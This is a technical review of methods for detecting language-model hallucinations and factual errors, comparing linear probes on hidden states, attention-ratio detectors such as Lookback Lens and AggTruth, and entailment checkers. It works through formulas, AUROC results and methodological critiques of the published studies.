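# Detecting language model errors with linear probes, attention features and text-based checkers: when the simple detector does as well

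## What a detector can read: text, attention weights and hidden states

Error detection for language models means estimating how likely a piece of generated text is to be wrong, without a person checking each answer. A large language model produces text one token (a word or a fragment of one) at a time, and its false sentences can be as fluent as its true ones. A detector turns something observable about the output into an error score. Whoever runs the system can then withhold a high-scoring answer, flag it for the user, or have the model try again.

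Some detectors use only the finished text. Others need access to the computation that produced it, and most of these use either attention weights, which record how much the model draws on each earlier token, or hidden states, the lists of numbers that carry its intermediate results from layer to layer. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) also considers the probabilities that the model assigns to possible next tokens and how much the meaning varies across several sampled answers. This report includes those two signals mainly for comparison. Its main question is whether a detector performs worse when it uses less information or processes that information more simply.

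### Two kinds of error

A contextual hallucination is output that a supplied document does not support. CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues (2023), in *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?*, collected real examples from Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta. One news article reported a forecast of six to nine hurricanes, but the model wrote "six to 11 hurricanes" in its summary. In another case, the model received a restaurant's name and price range and wrote that the restaurant was by the riverside, near an Indian restaurant. Nothing in the input contradicts the riverside location, but it is a hallucination because nothing supports it. A true statement can also be a hallucination. CH-Wang and colleagues accept that the Nubian goat is a British breed, but calling it one in a summary counts as a hallucination if the source article never mentions the breed's origin.

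A closed-book error is a false answer that a model gives from memory, without a supplied document. Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, give the example "Tiztoutine is a town in Africa located in the republic of Niger." Tiztoutine is in Morocco. They attribute such errors to the model being unable to revise a token after generating it. Many African countries have names that begin with "the republic of", so the phrase is a plausible continuation, but Morocco is a kingdom and no longer fits after those words. If they are right, a model may store the correct fact and still write the wrong one, so a detector might be able to find the error from the model's internals.

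A detector can identify a contextual hallucination by carefully comparing the model's answer with the input, which contains everything needed for the check. A closed-book error has no source document to compare against, so the evidence has to come from the model's memory or from a search, and detectors that measure attention to a document can't be used.

### One token through one layer

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) describes how a single token is processed by the network. The model first looks up a vector for the token. In Llama 2 7B, this vector is a list of 4,096 numbers and passes through 32 layers, each of which adds to it twice. The vector's value after a given layer is the token's hidden state at that layer.

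Attention supplies the first addition. Each layer of this model has 32 attention heads working side by side. A head multiplies the current token's vector by one matrix to get a query, *q*. It multiplies the vector of every token so far, the current one included, by two other matrices to get a key, *k*, and a value, *v*. The match between the current token *i* and a token *j* is then

score(i, j) = q_i · k_j / √d_k

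where d_k is the length of the query vector. A function called softmax turns these scores into positive shares that add up to 1:

α_ij = exp(score(i, j)) / Σ_m exp(score(i, m)), with m running over all tokens up to i.

These shares are the attention weights. If a head scored only three tokens, at 2, 1 and 0, their weights would be about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The head then adds up the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight. Another matrix converts the result back to 4,096 numbers, and the layer adds the output of all its heads to the token's vector.

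The second addition comes from a feedforward network, which works on the current token's vector alone and has no view of the other tokens. Leaving out some rescaling steps, the whole layer is

h(new) = h(old) + attention output + feedforward output.

After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks a token, adds it to the end of the text, and repeats the process.

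Attention weights are computed partway through a layer, while the hidden state is the sum of the components' outputs. Liang and colleagues point out that this sum does not preserve each component's contribution. One generally cannot recover which tokens each head attended to from a single token's hidden state. Attention weights also omit information, because they show where a head attended but not what it copied from there. A large weight on a token with a very short value vector adds almost nothing to the head's output. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) raises this as an objection to reading attention weights on their own. Attention weights are therefore a different measurement from the hidden state rather than a reduced version of it, and experiments are needed to determine which is more useful for finding errors.

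### The linear probe

A linear probe turns a hidden state into a probability of error with one weighted sum:

P(error) = sigmoid(w · h + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here *h* is the hidden state, *w* is a list of weights of the same length, and *b* is a number that shifts the result up or down. In a toy example, the hidden state is (0.5, 0.2, −0.4), the weights are (2, −1, 0.5), and *b* is −0.2. The weighted sum is 1 − 0.2 − 0.2 = 0.6, adding *b* gives 0.4, and the sigmoid of 0.4 is about 0.60.

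To train the probe, a researcher collects outputs labelled correct or wrong, runs the language model over each and stores the hidden states. Logistic regression, a standard fitting procedure, then adjusts *w* and *b* so that the probabilities match the labels as closely as possible, usually with a penalty on large weights (regularisation) to discourage memorising. Training sets only *w* and *b*, which total 4,097 values for a hidden state of 4,096 numbers, and leaves the language model's billions of parameters unchanged.

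Probes differ in which layers, tokens and model their hidden states come from. CH-Wang and colleagues trained a separate probe after each of the two additions in every layer and scored every token of the response. Azaria and Mitchell used only the hidden state at the final word of a sentence. *Grounding Probes* (Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski, 2026) averaged the hidden states over all tokens of the response, taking them from an observer model, which reads a finished response it did not write. The same formula can also take inputs other than hidden states. *Lookback Lens* (Chuang, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) replaces *h* with 1,024 attention features, one for each head in Llama 2 7B, which compare attention to the document with attention to the model's own output.

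A bigger classifier could find more complicated patterns than a single weighted sum, but it would take more compute and be more likely to memorise its training data. Rathmayr and colleagues add that a multilayer probe can compute the answer itself, so its success is weaker evidence that the hidden state already held the answer in plain form. A probe's score also doesn't show whether the language model uses what the probe finds.

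### The entailment model

The main text-only alternative, the entailment model, predates these methods. It predicts whether a claim follows from a document, a task also called natural language inference (NLI). FEVER, a common training set, has three labels: the passage supports the claim, refutes it, or does not contain enough information. The hurricane summary would get the label "refutes" and the riverside restaurant "not enough information". Both labels count as errors when detecting contextual hallucinations, so in practice the detector needs only the probability that the document supports the claim. Some systems first split a long response into single-sentence claims and reject the whole response if any claim fails.

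An entailment model takes only text as input, but it is usually a transformer with attention weights and hidden states of its own. Chuang and colleagues' strongest text-based baseline builds on DeBERTa-v3-base, a network of 86 million parameters, and was trained further on roughly 731,000 labelled pairs. It needs no access to the internals of the model that wrote the response, so it works just as well on closed commercial systems. The same is true of an observer-model probe, which also starts from text alone but reads the representations from which a verdict could come, whereas the entailment model outputs the verdict itself.

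### AUROC

Most of the comparisons report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that the detector scores a random error above a random correct output, counting a tie as half. Suppose a detector gives two errors the scores 0.9 and 0.6, and two correct outputs 0.7 and 0.2. Of the four pairs of one error and one correct output, three have the error scored higher, so the AUROC is 0.75. A detector that guesses at random gets 0.5, and a perfect one gets 1. A value well below 0.5 means the detector tends to score correct outputs above errors.

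*PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) uses AUROC as its main measure because it needs no cut-off score and does not shift with the proportion of errors in a dataset. Both properties are useful when datasets differ as much as these do. But AUROC does not show whether a particular cut-off will work, which a user needs to know. If all four scores in the example were halved, the AUROC would still be 0.75, but a system that flags everything above 0.5 would flag nothing.

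### The first SAPLMA experiment

Azaria and Mitchell introduced SAPLMA (Statement Accuracy Prediction, based on Language Model Activations) in a paper first posted in April 2023, and later comparisons often include it as a baseline. To study closed-book truth, they built 6,084 short sentences on six topics: cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and scientific facts. For the first five topics, they wrote true sentences from reference tables and made false ones by swapping in a value from another row. For example, they changed "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1" to "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34". For scientific facts, they asked ChatGPT for well-known facts and then for their opposites, and had two people check the results.

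Azaria and Mitchell ran each sentence through OPT-6.7b or Llama 2 7B, both small and old by now. They trained the classifier on five topics and tested it on the sixth, so it could not succeed just by learning which cities are in which countries. They repeated this with each topic held out in turn, and for five layers. They also tested the OPT classifiers, trained on all six topics, on 245 factual sentences that OPT had generated, which is closer to what a working detector has to do.

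| Layer (of 32) | OPT-6.7b, held-out topics | Llama 2 7B, held-out topics | OPT-6.7b, its own sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.65 | **0.83** | 0.56 |
| 20 | **0.71** | 0.81 | 0.60 |
| 24 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.61 |
| 28 | 0.65 | 0.73 | **0.64** |
| 32 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.62 |

The figures are accuracies, with 0.50 as chance on the held-out topics. An identical classifier on sentence vectors from BERT, an older text encoder, scored 0.54, as did asking OPT directly with a few worked examples in the prompt. The BERT result is more informative because it suggests that the wording of the sentences did not give the labels away. When the labels were randomly shuffled, the classifier reached only 62.5% on its own training data, compared with 86.4% with the real labels, so it was not simply memorising.

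The 71% and 83% in the paper's abstract are each the best result from five layers, selected on the test sentences themselves, so they are slightly inflated. The best layer for OPT was the 20th on the constructed sentences but the 28th on sentences OPT generated, a change that Azaria and Mitchell could not explain. Someone who had chosen layer 20 based on the first experiment would have got 0.60 in the second.

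The last column also shows why AUROC is useful. At layer 28, accuracy on OPT's own sentences was 0.64 but AUROC was 0.76. The classifier ranked the sentences fairly well, but its cut-off was too low, so it labelled about 70% of them true when just under half were. Azaria and Mitchell then used 30% of the sentences to choose a better cut-off, which averaged about 0.88, and accuracy on the rest rose to 0.71.

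The original SAPLMA classifier was a feedforward network with three hidden layers of 256, 128 and 64 units, not a linear probe. *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025), a follow-up study, also describes it this way. With an input of 4,096 numbers, the network has about 1.09 million trained values, about 266 times as many as logistic regression would need. Hussain and Kantarcioglu, however, use the name SAPLMA for logistic regression on the last token's hidden state at a single layer. Their SAPLMA scores are therefore results for a linear probe and should not be treated as results for the same method as the 2023 accuracies, which came from a small neural network.

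### Four senses of "simple"

Papers on error detection use "simple" in at least four senses, and claims that a simple detector "does as well" often hold for only one or two of them. Azaria and Mitchell, for example, called their million-parameter classifier simple, which it is compared with a language model.

A detector with few inputs doesn't necessarily use a simple classifier, and one with many inputs doesn't necessarily use a complex one. Lookback Lens reads 1,024 numbers and a probe on one hidden state of the same model reads 4,096, but both can classify with a single weighted sum. The original SAPLMA fed 4,096 inputs to a multilayer network. Hussain and Kantarcioglu's DRIFT uses logistic regression on 49,164 inputs, which it gets from the differences between hidden states at four layers of Llama 3.3 70B.

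Detectors also differ in how much computation they need. A probe's weighted sum takes very little, but a model has to produce the hidden state first. If the probe reads the model that wrote the answer, that work is already done. A separate observer model has to run its own pass over the text. Rathmayr and colleagues found that the observer took 60 to 198 milliseconds for this pass, depending on its size, while the probe's arithmetic took under 0.5 milliseconds. Methods that sample need even more computation. SelfCheckGPT needs ten extra passes through the model for each prompt, because it checks an answer for consistency against ten others drawn from the same prompt.

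Detectors also differ in how much labelled data they need, and SelfCheckGPT needs no labelled errors from the task at hand. Chuang and colleagues estimate that Lookback Lens needs around 1,000 to 2,000 annotated examples, and Rathmayr and colleagues fitted their probe on 15,090 annotated responses. The entailment model was trained on far more, 731,000 pairs, but other people labelled those, and anyone can download the finished model. CH-Wang and colleagues consider the need for labelled data from the right domain a key limitation of probing, because their probes did poorly on tasks other than the one they were trained on, so a new task may need new labels. The labelling is worth the effort for a service that answers millions of questions of one kind, because the resulting check adds almost no delay, but a team with a few hundred documents of a new kind may well find the slower ready-made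 checker simpler.

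## Lookback Lens: attention ratios against hidden states and entailment models

Chuang and colleagues built Lookback Lens to detect contextual hallucinations. They suspected that a model is more likely to invent details when it attends less to the document and more to its own output so far. They measured this balance with one number per attention head, trained a logistic regression on these numbers, and compared it with probes on hidden states and with two entailment models. In their abstract, they call the simple classifier "as effective as" both alternatives. Their results support this in some settings, but in others one detector is clearly better.

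### The lookback ratio

Suppose a prompt has N tokens and the model has already written t − 1 tokens of its response. To produce token t, each head distributes its attention weights over all of them. Chuang and colleagues take the average weight on each part:

A(context) = (total weight on the prompt) / N

A(new) = (total weight on the response so far) / (t − 1)

The lookback ratio compares the two averages:

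ratio = A(context) / (A(context) + A(new)).

For example, suppose a prompt has 100 tokens, the response so far has 20, and one head places 0.6 of its weight on the prompt and 0.4 on the response. The average weight per token is 0.006 for the prompt and 0.02 for the response, so the ratio is 0.006 / 0.026, or about 0.23. The ratio is low even though most of the weight is on the prompt, because the average response token receives over three times as much weight as the average prompt token.

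Using averages corrects for response length. If a head spread its attention evenly over every token, a 100-token prompt's total share would fall from 0.83 after 20 new tokens to 0.50 after 100, while the lookback ratio would stay at 0.5.

*LEMON* (2026), a later paper on monitoring language models, describes a low ratio as a sign that the model attended mostly to its own response and may be hallucinating. The ratio does not show which part of the prompt a head attended to, so a head that attends to the wrong paragraph can get the same ratio as one that attends to the right one. Matys, Eliasz and colleagues (2025) point out in *AggTruth* that "context" means the whole prompt, including the instructions and the user's question as well as the document.

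### From 1,024 ratios to one score

Each response token has 1,024 ratios, one for each attention head in Llama 2 7B. To judge a span of text, Chuang and colleagues average each head's ratio over the tokens in the span. If a head's ratios for three tokens are 0.23, 0.30 and 0.19, its average is 0.24. The 1,024 averages replace the hidden state as the input to a logistic regression, which has 1,025 trained values.

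Lookback Lens outputs the probability that the document supports the span, so a low score signals an error. Some heads have negative weights, so more attention to the prompt does not always raise the score.

Chuang and colleagues tested two ways of choosing spans. In the first, an annotator has marked the unsupported passages, and the detector only has to tell them apart from supported text. In the second, the detector scores every window of eight consecutive tokens, and a window counts as an error if it overlaps an unsupported passage. The second task is harder, because seven of the eight tokens may be supported, but it is closer to real use, where nobody has marked the errors in advance.

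### The data and the labels

Llama 2 7B Chat, which is tuned for conversation, generated the text. It summarised 1,000 news articles from the CNN/DM dataset and answered 2,655 questions from Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. Each question came with three documents. The middle one contained the answer, and the other two were irrelevant.

GPT-4o then judged whether each response followed from its source and listed any unsupported phrases. It accepted 49.6% of the summaries and 67.8% of the answers. Chuang and colleagues did not use an existing dataset, HaluEval, because GPT-3.5 wrote its hallucinated examples and people wrote its correct ones, so a classifier could have succeeded by learning to recognise the writer. In their own data, the same model wrote both the errors and the correct text.

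When people checked a sample of GPT-4o's verdicts, a majority of reviewers agreed with it on 68 of 70 summaries and 47 of 50 answers. But the reviewers saw GPT-4o's verdict before giving their own, which may have swayed them, and the 70 summaries came from XSum, a different news dataset. Reviewers also gave only one yes-or-no judgement per example, so the check is weaker evidence that GPT-4o marked the right words, and the detectors learned from those marks.

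Matys and colleagues later used GPT-4o with their own prompt to label the same Llama model's summaries of CNN/DM articles, and GPT-4o accepted 74.4% of them. Either the summaries or GPT-4o's standard must have differed a lot between the two studies. In their human check, one expert annotated 75 samples and agreed with GPT-4o at a Cohen's kappa of 0.7, which corrects for chance agreement and is 1 when agreement is perfect.

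### The competing detectors

Chuang and colleagues trained the hidden-state probes with the same procedure, but replaced the 1,024 ratios with the 4,096 numbers of a hidden state. They trained separate probes on layers 24, 28 and 32. Chuang explains in his doctoral thesis, *Towards Factual and Trustworthy Large Language Models* (2026), that they chose these layers following Azaria and Mitchell, who found layers near the 28th most effective.

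That finding applied to sentences OPT-6.7b had generated itself. On Llama 2 7B, Azaria and Mitchell got their weakest results from layers 24, 28 and 32. Their task was to judge whether statements were true without a source text, so the best layer for detecting contextual hallucinations could well be different. Still, the comparison may not have used the strongest hidden-state detector.

Chuang and colleagues addressed this in an appendix, but only for eight-token windows. They tried probes on layer 20 alone, on four layers joined into one list of 16,384 numbers, and on the average and maximum over all 32 layers. Tested on the other task, these probes had AUROCs between 0.567 and 0.595, about the same as for the original three layers. Choosing a better layer therefore seems unlikely to change the window results much. They report no such test for marked spans, where the comparison is closer.

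One of the two entailment models is Vectara's ready-made checker, trained on about 731,000 pairs. Chuang and colleagues trained the other, starting from the same DeBERTa network and using the same summaries and answers as Lookback Lens.

### Marked spans: close to a tie with hidden states

The next table gives AUROC on marked spans. For the within-task columns, Chuang and colleagues split one dataset in two, trained on one half and tested on the other, then swapped the halves. For the transfer columns, they trained on one task and tested on the other. Vectara's model was not trained on either task, so its two scores are its results on summaries and on answers.

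| Detector | Within QA | Within summaries | QA to summaries | Summaries to QA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention ratios | 0.912 | **0.888** | **0.853** | 0.820 |
| Hidden state, layer 24 | **0.920** | 0.831 | 0.813 | 0.830 |
| Hidden state, layer 28 | 0.914 | 0.833 | 0.836 | **0.847** |
| Hidden state, layer 32 | 0.896 | 0.825 | 0.794 | 0.818 |
| DeBERTa, same data | – | – | 0.551 | 0.710 |
| Vectara's model | – | – | 0.766 | 0.586 |

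Attention ratios transfer slightly better than layer 28 from answers to summaries and slightly worse from summaries to answers. Averaged over both directions, attention ratios score 0.837 and layer 28 scores 0.842. This comparison slightly favors layer 28, which was picked as the best of three layers after seeing the test results. When trained and tested on the same task, the two are level on answers, and attention ratios score 0.055 higher on summaries.

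"As effective as" is a fair description of these numbers. In the body of the paper, Chuang and colleagues call Lookback Lens slightly better than the hidden-state classifier. In transfer between tasks, it does better on average than the classifier using hidden states from layer 24 or 32, but not the one using layer 28.

Chuang and colleagues give no error bars, but the instructions published with their code include the output of another run. In that run, the within-task score on summaries was 0.872, compared with 0.888 in the paper, and both transfer scores were the same. Gaps of one or two hundredths in the within-task columns therefore mean little.

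Marked spans also inflate every detector's score to some extent. An unsupported span is often a short phrase, while a supported span can be a whole response or all the text before the first error. A classifier may therefore tell them apart partly by length and position rather than by truth alone.

### Eight-token windows: a reversal

| Detector | Within QA | Within summaries | QA to summaries | Summaries to QA |
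|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention ratios | 0.871 | 0.853 | **0.661** | **0.660** |
| Hidden state, layer 24 | **0.974** | **0.974** | 0.583 | 0.583 |
| Hidden state, layer 28 | 0.973 | 0.952 | 0.577 | 0.588 |
| Hidden state, layer 32 | 0.971 | 0.948 | 0.561 | 0.594 |
| DeBERTa, same data | – | – | 0.530 | 0.649 |
| Vectara's model | – | – | 0.571 | 0.618 |

(The layer-24 scores are identical in both directions, which may be a copying error. Chuang's thesis repeats them.)

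On windows, the hidden-state probes score about 0.10 higher than Lookback Lens within a task and about 0.07 lower on transfer, even with the best layer chosen each time. Neither result fits the claim that Lookback Lens is "as effective as" a hidden-state detector. Chuang and colleagues attribute the reversal to overfitting, with the hidden-state probes memorising details of their training data that don't help on another task.

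On marked spans, all the hidden-state probes scored 1.000 on their training data, which suggests that they memorised it. A probe with 4,097 parameters can usually fit any set of labels on that many examples or fewer, and half of the thousand summaries are very unlikely to have produced more spans than that. Chuang and colleagues also left the penalty on large weights at the software's default, which may have been too weak for hidden states.

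But a probe that only memorises should also do badly on held-out data from the same task, and these probes scored up to 0.974 on held-out windows. They scored between 0.825 and 0.920 on marked spans, although that task is easier. Attention ratios scored lower on windows than on marked spans, as expected.

One possible explanation is that the training and test halves of the data overlapped. A response of 60 tokens contains 53 windows of eight tokens, and each shares seven tokens with the next. If the windows were split at random, three quarters of those in the test half would have at least one immediate neighbour in the training half, nearly always with the same label. A probe could then score well by recognising the passage. Keeping all the windows from a response in the same half would prevent this. The paper, the thesis and the instructions for the code do not specify whether Chuang and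 colleagues split the data by window or by response.

The paper's results on Llama 2 13B suggest that the halves of the two-way split did overlap. That experiment trained Lookback Lens on 2,499 questions from the training portion of Natural Questions and tested it on the test portion, so no response could appear in both sets. The AUROC on marked spans was 0.933, slightly above the 0.912 from the two-way split on the 7B model. On windows it was only 0.637, compared with 0.871 on the 7B model. The model and the supplied documents differed between experiments, but those differences did not lower the AUROC on marked spans.

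Matys and colleagues, who also used overlapping eight-token windows, saw a similar drop. Their hidden-state probes for Llama 2 7B scored 0.94 to 0.98 in cross-validation, which repeatedly holds out part of the training data, but 0.68 to 0.74 on a new dataset for the same task. Lookback Lens, which they retrained with the published script, fell from 0.83 to 0.75 on question answering and from 0.88 to 0.70 on summaries. Some of the drop would have happened even with a clean split, because a new dataset is harder.

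If the halves did overlap, the within-task window scores are too high for both detectors, and more so for hidden states, which make it easier to recognise a passage. Changing the task would then have lowered the scores less than it seems to have, because even a clean test on the same task gave only 0.637. The transfer scores themselves are unaffected, since the two tasks share no responses.

Transfer on windows is therefore the best evidence in the paper that attention ratios have an advantage over hidden states, but the result is modest. An AUROC of 0.66 means that, given one window with an error and one without, the detector ranks them in the wrong order about a third of the time. When Matys and colleagues retrained the detector, it transferred in only one direction. It scored 0.68 when trained on answers and tested on CNN/DM summaries, but 0.52, almost chance, when trained on summaries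 and tested on Natural Questions.

Ranking windows is also easier than marking errors. *Hallucinated Span Detection with Multi-View Attention Features* (2025) includes Lookback Lens as a baseline for flagging individual tokens in text from Llama 3 8B. Lookback Lens found only 12.6% of the hallucinated tokens in its best setting and almost none in others. Hallucinated tokens are rare, and the classifier had learned to predict "no hallucination" nearly every time. AUROC can hide this failure because it doesn't depend on the cut-off used to flag tokens.

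### Whether the entailment models had a fair test

Attention ratios beat Vectara's model in all four transfer columns, by 0.042 to 0.234. The phrase "as effective as" understates this result, but the test put the entailment models at a disadvantage.

Entailment models are trained to judge whole claims, and eight tokens from the middle of a sentence often don't contain one. A window might read "place on their list of highest", which no document can support or contradict. Chuang and colleagues do not describe how they turned a span into a claim for these models. If they supplied only the words in the span, the entailment models had less information than Lookback Lens, because the language model computed its attention weights with access to the whole prompt and all the preceding text.

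The training data for Vectara's model also differed from the test data. Chuang and colleagues describe its 731,000 examples as annotated summarisation data in the main text, but their appendix lists the sources as FEVER, Vitamin C and PAWS. FEVER and Vitamin C pair short claims with evidence, and PAWS pairs sentences that may or may not be paraphrases. A model trained on these has to adapt to long news articles and fragments of summaries, whereas Lookback Lens learned from spans cut the same way as the test spans.

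Chuang and colleagues trained their own DeBERTa model on the right kind of data, but on only 1,000 summaries or 2,655 answers. It scored close to chance on summaries. In one of the four transfer tests, however, this small text-only model did almost as well as attention ratios trained on the same labels. After training on summaries, it scored 0.649 on windows from answers, compared with 0.660 for attention ratios, and outperformed every hidden-state probe.

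Both entailment models are also about eighty times smaller than Llama 2 7B. Lookback Lens adds only 1,025 trained values, but its inputs come from the larger model's computation. Beating two small checkers does not show that attention weights contain information a text-only detector cannot find. The labels in this experiment came from GPT-4o, a text-only checker, so by the paper's own measure of truth, a large enough model can do the task from the text alone, though at a much higher cost per response.

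The comparison supports using attention ratios when someone already runs Llama 2 7B and has one or two thousand labelled responses. Training a detector on these ratios was a better use of the labels than training a small entailment model, and the detector ranked errors better than the ready-made entailment model.

### Steering the model with a detector

Chuang and colleagues also used the detectors to guide the model as it generated text. The model computes its attention weights before it picks the next token, so every candidate token has the same ratios and a detector based on attention can't choose between them. The researchers therefore had the model sample eight continuations of eight tokens each, used the detector to score them, added the best one to the text, and repeated this until the response was complete.

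In one example, the model summarised an article about Beyoncé's earnings. Without guidance, it wrote that she had earned an estimated $100 million, a figure not in the article. With guidance, Lookback Lens scored a continuation containing that figure at 0.05, and one about her endorsement deals and surprise album, which the article does mention, at 0.94. An earlier candidate with an invented figure of $30 million scored 0.65, which is above one half, but other candidates scored 0.97 and 0.99. Guidance only requires the detector to rank the candidates correctly, so a poor cut-off does not affect the result.

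Chuang and colleagues trained the detector on CNN/DM summaries and tested it on 1,000 articles from XSum and on Natural Questions. The table gives the percentage of correct responses. "No guidance" means greedy decoding, in which the model always takes its most probable next token.

| Detector used as guide | XSum summaries | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 49.0 | 71.2 |
| Attention ratios | 58.6 | **74.2** |
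| Vectara's model | **59.0** | **74.2** |
| DeBERTa, same data | 44.1 | 72.5 |
| Hidden state, layer 24 | 47.5 | 73.9 |
| Hidden state, layer 28 | 48.9 | 73.0 |
| Hidden state, layer 32 | 48.3 | 73.9 |

On XSum, using attention ratios to choose among eight candidate continuations cut the number of summaries with errors from 510 to 414. Hidden-state probes, trained on the same data and used to choose among the same eight candidates, gave no improvement, so sampling several continuations was probably not enough to produce the gain. On Natural Questions, however, the hidden-state probes did nearly as well as attention ratios, so their failure was specific to summaries.

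Attention ratios and Vectara's model tie in the table, which uses eight-token continuations, but not at every length. On XSum, Vectara's model led by 57.3% to 53.2% with four tokens and by 62.1% to 57.7% with sixteen. Each score comes from a single run on 1,000 summaries, so a gap of about four points could be chance, but Vectara's model was ahead at all three lengths. Its score also rose steadily as the continuations got longer, which fits the idea that short fragments had lowered its score in the detection test. On Natural Questions, the only clear gap was at four tokens, where attention ratios led by 75.4% to 73.7%.

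The XSum evaluation may have slightly favoured Lookback Lens, because GPT-4o both labelled the detector's training data and judged which summaries were correct. The detector could have gained from learning GPT-4o's quirks, whereas Vectara's model was not trained on GPT-4o's labels. The Natural Questions results don't have this problem, because Chuang and colleagues scored them by looking for the known answer in the response.

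Another test used 50 conversational questions from MT-Bench, with GPT-4o rating how faithful each reply was to the earlier conversation from 1 to 10. Attention ratios raised the average from 6.08 to 6.27, and the hidden-state probes lowered it to between 5.49 and 5.71. Fifty questions are too few for the small gain to mean much.

Guidance is much slower than detection. Scoring takes almost no time, but the model has to write eight continuations for each one it keeps, and Chuang and colleagues report 20 to 30 seconds per response with the 7B model. Guidance also can't help when all eight continuations are wrong.

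### From the 7B model to the 13B model

A probe trained on one model's hidden states normally doesn't work on another's, because the values mean different things in each model. A lookback ratio means the same thing in any transformer, but a head in one model has no obvious counterpart in another. The number of heads can also differ, so the detector trained on Llama 2 7B takes 1,024 ratios as input, while Llama 2 13B produces 1,600.

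Chuang and colleagues ran the 7B and 13B models over the same text, written by the 7B model, and recorded each head's average ratio. They used linear regression to predict each of the 7B model's ratios from the 13B model's 1,600 ratios. The 7B detector could then score the predicted ratios as if they came from the 7B model. The detector stayed the same, and Chuang and colleagues describe this as transfer without retraining. But the mapping between the models has over 1.6 million fitted values, far more than the detector's 1,025. Fitting the mapping requires text that both models have processed, but no error labels.

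| Training and test data | Marked spans, 13B detector | Marked spans, 7B detector | Windows, 13B detector | Windows, 7B detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QA to summaries | 0.840 | 0.735 | 0.604 | 0.588 |
| Summaries to QA | 0.843 | 0.782 | 0.608 | 0.605 |
| QA to new QA | 0.933 | 0.806 | 0.637 | 0.624 |

All of these are AUROC scores on the 13B model. Using the 7B detector lowers them by 0.06 to 0.13 on marked spans and by less than 0.02 on windows, where they were already low. Chuang and colleagues did not try the same mapping with hidden states, so they did not establish that attention ratios transfer between models better than hidden states do.

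Lookback Lens then used the 7B detector to guide the 13B model. On XSum, the share of correct summaries rose from 52.9% to 56.1%, but a gain of 3.2 points on 1,000 summaries could be due to chance. A detector trained on the 13B model reached 57.9%, and Vectara's entailment model reached 59.6%. On Natural Questions, a 7B detector trained on other questions raised accuracy from 74.0% to 76.4%, while one trained on summaries lowered it to 73.7%. Vectara's model needed no mapping between the 7B and 13B models because it reads only text.

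The mapping may be unnecessary if one model can process another's finished response. Chuang and colleagues argued that attention weights mean more when they come from the model that wrote the text, but *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports good results for Lookback Lens when Qwen3-14B processes responses from several other open models. A detector using Qwen3-14B's lookback ratios reached an AUROC of 0.838, compared with 0.819 for the paper's own features. Combining the two sets raised the score to 0.866, so the lookback ratios added information that the other features lacked.

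## Attention against hidden states again: AggTruth and the observer-model probe

Two studies from mid-2025 compared attention features with hidden states again and reached opposite rankings. Matys and colleagues found in June that attention features carried over to new tasks better than hidden states did. A month later, O'Neill, Chalnev and colleagues (2025) reported in *A Single Direction of Truth* that a linear probe on hidden states beat Lookback Lens and three other baselines by 5 to 27 points. The studies used different text, kinds of error and metrics, and these differences may explain most of the disagreement.

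### AggTruth: attention to the passage alone

Lookback Lens counts attention to the whole prompt. Matys and colleagues suspected that this makes it sensitive to changes in the instructions and the question, so their detector, AggTruth, uses only the attention weights on the supplied passage.

The simplest version, Sum, adds up a head's weights on the passage for each response token. If a head puts 0.5 of its weight on the passage, 0.1 on the instructions and question, and 0.4 on the response so far, Sum is 0.5. Sum tends to fall as the response grows, so the researchers proposed also giving the classifier the passage's share of all the tokens so far.

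The other three versions measure how a head spreads its attention. Entropy is

entropy = −Σ a_i log₂ a_i,

where a_i is the weight on passage token i. A head that puts all its weight on one token scores 0, and a head that splits it evenly between four scores 2. CosSim measures how closely a head's weights resemble those of the other heads in its layer, on the theory that heads become alike when the model has no clear focus. JS-Div measures how far a head's weights are from the average for its layer.

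Matys and colleagues also shifted the features by one token. The model computes its attention weights at each step before choosing a token, so the researchers suggest describing each token by the weights from the next step, after the model has read it.

As in Lookback Lens, the classifier is a logistic regression on one number per attention head, averaged over eight-token windows. AggTruth can also drop some heads. One selection method adds a column of random numbers to the training data, fits the classifier several times, and keeps the heads that repeatedly get a larger weight than the random column. Other methods keep the heads that correlate best with the labels, those whose median differs most between errors and correct text, or those whose weights stay nonzero under a penalty that pushes small weights to zero.

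### Attention transfers better, with some help from head selection

The researchers collected responses from four models. Each model answered 1,535 questions from Natural Questions (NQ) and 896 from HotPotQA, and summarised 1,000 articles from CNN/DM and 1,000 from XSum. The researchers trained one set of detectors on NQ and another on CNN/DM. For the same-task test, they ran the NQ detectors on HotPotQA and the CNN/DM detectors on XSum, so no response could appear in both training and test data.

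The hidden-state baseline averages the hidden states in a window, taken from the last layer (L) or from layers L−4 and L−8 (layers 32, 28 and 24 in Llama 2 7B). Matys and colleagues retrained Lookback Lens only for Llama 2 7B because the detector's code was hard to adapt to other models. The table gives AUROC for Llama 2 7B, with the same-task tests in the first and fourth columns.

| Detector | NQ to HotPotQA | NQ to XSum | NQ to CNN/DM | CNN/DM to XSum | CNN/DM to HotPotQA | CNN/DM to NQ |
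|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden state, layer 24 | 0.717 | 0.625 | 0.629 | 0.700 | 0.707 | 0.628 |
| Hidden state, layer 28 | 0.727 | 0.603 | 0.623 | 0.691 | 0.704 | 0.611 |
| Hidden state, layer 32 | 0.739 | 0.605 | 0.621 | 0.678 | 0.660 | 0.573 |
| Lookback Lens, retrained | **0.752** | 0.643 | 0.681 | 0.700 | 0.523 | 0.521 |
| AggTruth Sum | 0.723 | **0.670** | **0.710** | **0.706** | **0.724** | **0.660** |

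Lookback Lens beats every hidden-state probe when trained on answers, but when trained on summaries it is close to chance on answers. AggTruth Sum uses the same attention weights and works in both directions, so how a detector condenses attention matters a great deal.

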